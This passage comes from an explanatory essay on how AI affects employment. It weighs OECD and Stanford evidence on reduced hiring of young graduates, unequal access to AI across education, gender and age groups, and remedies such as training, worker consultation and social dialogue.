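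A more serious problem for the AI explanation is that the gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires. That could mean young graduates were struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. It could also mean AI is best at the kind of written knowledge people learn at university, in which case accounting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. The data can't yet separate these explanations.

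It seems fairly certain that the gap exists, but less certain how large it is or how much of it is due to AI. Some of the differences between exposed and less exposed occupations began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and following only firms that existed throughout the period leaves out start-ups, which may hire more young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, adds that the estimates have become more sensitive to how the researchers account for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

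Other researchers have also found less hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute where Brynjolfsson is a senior fellow. The evidence from Canada is less clear. Employment there generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in both exposed and unexposed occupations, but growth was weaker among younger employees. Coding-intensive jobs grew about as fast as others, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated, which resembles the American pattern. The weaker growth among young employees in general could have causes other than AI.

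### Why the total can hide a large effect

New entrants can lose many jobs while total employment barely changes, because most people with a job this year already had one last year. In a hypothetical economy with 1,000 workers, 400 are in exposed occupations. Each year 40 of the 400 retire or leave for good, and employers normally replace them with 40 beginners. If AI allows employers to manage with 30 beginners one year, hiring in those occupations falls by 25%, but total employment falls by only 1%.

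| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings for beginners in exposed occupations | 40 | 30 | −25% |
| Employment in exposed occupations | 400 | 390 | −2.5% |
| Total employment | 1,000 | 990 | −1% |

Beginners have lost a quarter of their openings, while total employment has fallen by 1%, or ten jobs. If employers elsewhere create ten extra jobs, total employment doesn't fall at all. Nobody has been laid off, and a survey of the 390 people still in exposed occupations would find that they had all kept their jobs.

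Broecke's claim that AI has eliminated few jobs is therefore well supported for employment as a whole, but much less reassuring for new graduates in exposed fields. The ten missing beginners may find other work, perhaps in jobs that make less use of what they studied. Employers may notice the loss later, since the beginners they don't hire today would have become experienced staff in ten years.

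## Who may gain and who may be left behind

Broecke has worried more about workers with little education than about young graduates, even though, on Broecke's own account, workers with little education are among the least exposed to AI. A cleaner would seem safer than a lawyer, because AI can draft contracts but can barely do a cleaner's work.

The argument makes more sense if exposure is an opportunity as well as a threat:

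1. AI can do some of the tasks in an exposed job, such as an accountant's, so the accountant can save time by using it.
2. This only works if the accountant has access to the tools and knows how to use them.
3. The accountant spends the time saved on other tasks, such as advising clients, which may be more valuable and more enjoyable.
4. The accountant produces more and may eventually earn more, while the cleaner's work and pay stay the same.

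When AI benefits accountants but not cleaners, cleaners fall behind even if they are no worse off than before. But less educated workers also face a more direct threat from robots and other machines. In *Who will be the workers most affected by AI?*, which Broecke supervised, Lane found that 22% of workers without upper secondary education were in occupations at high risk of automation, compared with 2% of university graduates.

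The fourth step has the least evidence. Green, Salvi del Pero and Verhagen, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market*, report that pay stayed the same for the most affected workers in 84% of the OECD's case studies and rose in 15%. Lane also found little sign that exposure to AI affected wage growth differently across groups. People who can build or maintain AI systems earn more, but they make up at most 0.3% of employment in OECD countries.

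### What AI users told the OECD

Broecke's evidence comes mainly from the OECD's 2022 survey of workers in manufacturing and finance. Among AI users with a university degree, 74% said AI had improved their enjoyment of work and 63% said it had improved their mental health, compared with 51% and 45% of those without a degree. Broecke concludes that highly skilled workers may adapt to AI more easily.

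They may also have better jobs in which to use AI. Green and colleagues note that people who develop AI, or who manage others using it, reported the greatest improvement in enjoyment of their work, while workers whose managers use AI to assign or monitor their work were among the least likely to report any improvement. Whatever their qualifications, an analyst who decides when to consult a chatbot has much more control over AI than a packer whose shifts are set by an algorithm.

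Among AI users, 90% of those who had received training said AI had improved their performance, compared with 70% of those who had not. Workers whose employers consulted staff were also nearly 20 percentage points more likely than other workers to report better performance.

Broecke writes in his essay that training "makes workers more likely" to report a good result. In their working paper, Lane, Williams and Broecke are more careful, writing only that training and consultation are "associated with better outcomes". That association could appear even if training had no effect. Suppose that AI improves performance for 90% of workers in well-run firms and 70% in badly run ones, and that only the well-run firms train their staff. A survey would then find improved performance among 90% of trained workers and 70% of the rest.

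The survey also covered only people who were in work after their employer adopted AI, so it missed anyone who had lost a job because of AI or left because they couldn't cope with it. If those people were less likely to have degrees than the workers surveyed, the true gap between graduates and others is wider than it appears in the survey.

Nakavachara (2025) analysed the individual answers and found the largest improvements among workers born between 1981 and 1996. Younger workers reported a benefit only in enjoyment, not in mental or physical health. Growing up with digital technology does not seem to guarantee a better experience of AI at work.

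### Exposure and access by group

Lane compared people who work in exposed occupations with people who use AI, and the two groups only partly overlap. The table also gives the share of each group in occupations at high risk of automation. Lane's cutoff for high risk includes far fewer jobs than the cutoff used for the OECD's 27% figure.

| Group | Exposure to AI | Share at high risk of automation | Likelihood of using AI |
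|---|---|---|---|
| University-educated | Higher | 2% | Higher |
| Not university-educated | Lower | 12% with upper secondary education, 22% with less | Lower |
| Men | About the same as women | 12% | Higher |
| Women | About the same as men | 6% | Lower |
| Aged 55 to 69 | Lower than ages 30 to 54 | 10% | Lower |
| Born abroad | Lower | 12% | Higher |
| Native-born | Higher | 8% | Lower |

Education makes the largest difference to exposure. People with tertiary education make up 70% of the workforce in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 9% in the least exposed fifth. Education also explains about half of the difference in exposure between native-born and foreign-born workers, and most of the difference between age groups.

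Men and women have similar average exposure to AI, but they do different kinds of work. Women hold 40% of jobs in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which includes chief executives and IT professionals. The next fifth, which includes keyboard clerks and customer service clerks, is the only one in which women hold a majority of jobs (51%). The AI Capability Gap index puts clerical work closest to what AI can do, so the similar averages probably understate the risk to women. According to *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), 8.5% of women's jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 3.9% of men's.

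Women have also been moving into exposed professions. Their share of chief executives rose from 32% to 39% between 2012 and 2022, and their employment grew faster than men's in highly exposed occupations. Lane interprets this as women continuing to enter male-dominated work, so it is weak evidence about the effect of AI. But it does mean "women" is too broad a category for deciding who needs help. A clerk without a degree, whose tasks AI can do and whose employer offers no training, is in a much weaker position than a chief executive.

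Older workers may be left behind partly because of what employers believe about them. In a 2023 slide, Broecke warns that some groups may be left behind, but the chart below the warning shows only which groups employers expected AI to help or harm. Lane reports that employers expected the most harm to older and low-skilled workers. A manager who assumes that a 60-year-old can't learn to use AI may not offer training, which then makes the prediction come true. However, Lane notes that long service may protect older workers from losing their jobs.

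Lane's method gives everyone in an occupation in a given country the same score, so it cannot show whether beginners are worse off than experienced colleagues. For example, a newly qualified scientist and the head of the laboratory look equally exposed.

### Will AI widen the gap or narrow it?

Access to AI is still unequal. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports a European Central Bank survey in which 61% of highly educated workers used AI, compared with 37% of the less educated. Among users, average use ranged only from 2.5 to 2.9 days a week across groups, so the main divide is between people who use AI and people who don't. If every user saved the three hours a week that the median user reported, the saving averaged over users and non-users would be about 1.8 hours for highly educated workers and 1.1 hours for the less educated.

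The OECD (2026) says in a brief that AI is "raising the skills bar". In another publication, it warns that gaps in wages, job quality and productivity may widen unless workers get help to develop the skills they need.

Experiments provide the best evidence that AI could narrow the gap. In the call-centre study that Broecke cited in 2024, agents who got AI suggestions resolved 14% more calls an hour, and the least experienced gained most. The AI seems to have passed on the habits of the best agents. Green and colleagues also describe an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, in which business professionals wrote texts with or without ChatGPT. The weakest writers became better and faster with it, while the strongest only became faster.

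These results may not apply to most professional work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that more than 70% of experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Inexperienced people tended to gain most from AI in those tasks, but results for complex work were mixed. Some participants also submitted the AI's answer unchanged. Their work improved, but they may have learned nothing, and an employer might reasonably doubt that it needed them.

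Beginners may also be highly skilled. A junior programmer may have a master's degree, so helping junior programmers catch up with senior ones doesn't help low-skilled workers such as cleaners. Beginners also have to be hired before AI can help them at work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in exposed occupations, which suggests that employers may be using AI to manage with fewer beginners, even if it makes each one more productive.

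AI could also narrow the gap by weakening the position of professionals. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that the effect on pay depends on which tasks a technology takes over. If AI does an accountant's bookkeeping and leaves the difficult tax questions, expertise matters more and accountants may earn more. If it also lets people without accounting training answer the tax questions, more people can compete for the work and accountants may earn less. On online freelance platforms, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, has fallen by 20 to 50%.

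Job advertisements showed early signs of something similar. Another study that Broecke supervised, Green's *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market* (2024), examined advertisements from ten OECD countries over about a decade. In highly exposed occupations, the share asking for at least one cognitive, emotional or digital skill rose by 8 percentage points. The shares asking for management skills and for business skills such as budgeting and accounting each rose by more than 5 points.

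This could have happened for many reasons unrelated to AI, so Green also compared similar workplaces with different levels of exposure. Demand for cognitive, digital, management and business skills was beginning to fall in the more exposed workplaces. Demand for physical and production skills rose, perhaps because higher productivity created more work for other staff.

Green's results suggest that AI can reduce the value of some skills that Broecke expected to protect highly educated workers. They don't show that firms wanted fewer professionals, since more exposed workplaces advertised slightly more jobs overall. The effects were also small, and the most recent advertisements were from 2021 and 2022, so the data mostly predate ChatGPT.

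The evidence that AI widens the gap between workers is stronger for access to AI, while the evidence that it narrows the gap comes mostly from comparing people who do the same job. Neither shows what will happen to inequality across the whole economy. Even if the gap narrows, low-paid workers may not benefit. If a translator's pay falls and a cleaner's stays the same, their pay becomes more equal, but the cleaner is no better off.

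### Is this job polarisation?

The outcome closest to what Broecke describes is that skilled workers pull ahead of others in pay and job quality, without any change in the number of jobs. If AI mainly replaced clerks, it would continue the "job polarisation" that earlier computers caused, in which the middle of the pay scale shrinks. That term would be wrong if AI mainly replaced managers, engineers and lawyers, because the top would shrink instead.

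*Artificial intelligence and the labour market* (Broecke, 2023), the introduction to the AI chapters of that year's *Employment Outlook*, warns that the unequal risks of automation "could harm inclusiveness". "Inequality" describes this concern better than "polarisation", a word Broecke uses in neither the introduction nor the 2022 essay.

### Training, consultation and social dialogue

Broecke's first remedy is training. In the 2022 survey, 42% of employers said a lack of skills had been a barrier to adopting AI, which gives them a reason to train staff. About two-thirds of companies said they used training to meet changing skill needs, while fewer than half said they used recruitment. But firms have most reason to train the people they expect to use AI, and little reason to train clerks whose jobs they plan to cut, so Broecke wants governments to encourage employers to train their staff.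 Broecke also notes that much of the training needed to develop and adopt AI takes place in formal education. Lane suggests aiming programmes at women, older workers and people without tertiary education, and helping graduates who have to change jobs.

The second remedy is to consult workers before introducing AI. They often know things about a job that managers and developers don't, such as which easy tasks give them a rest between difficult ones. Green and colleagues describe a Canadian manufacturer where the developers left some easy tasks to people for this reason. Consultation costs little compared with the technology, so it may be worth trying even though the survey can't show that it causes better results.

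Broecke also recommends social dialogue, meaning negotiation between employers and workers' representatives, sometimes with governments. It can give workers more power than consultation because a collective agreement binds the employer, who could otherwise listen to staff and then ignore them. European employers and unions in insurance and telecommunications have signed framework agreements that cover transparency in data use and protection against bias. Few other agreements on AI existed when Broecke wrote in 2023. Broecke acknowledges that union membership has declined in many countries and that negotiators on both sides often know too little about AI.

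All three remedies work best for people who already have a job, especially if their employer trains its staff or negotiates with a union. They do much less for graduates looking for their first job, who have no employer to train or consult them. Public training could reach these graduates, but it won't help much if firms need fewer beginners.
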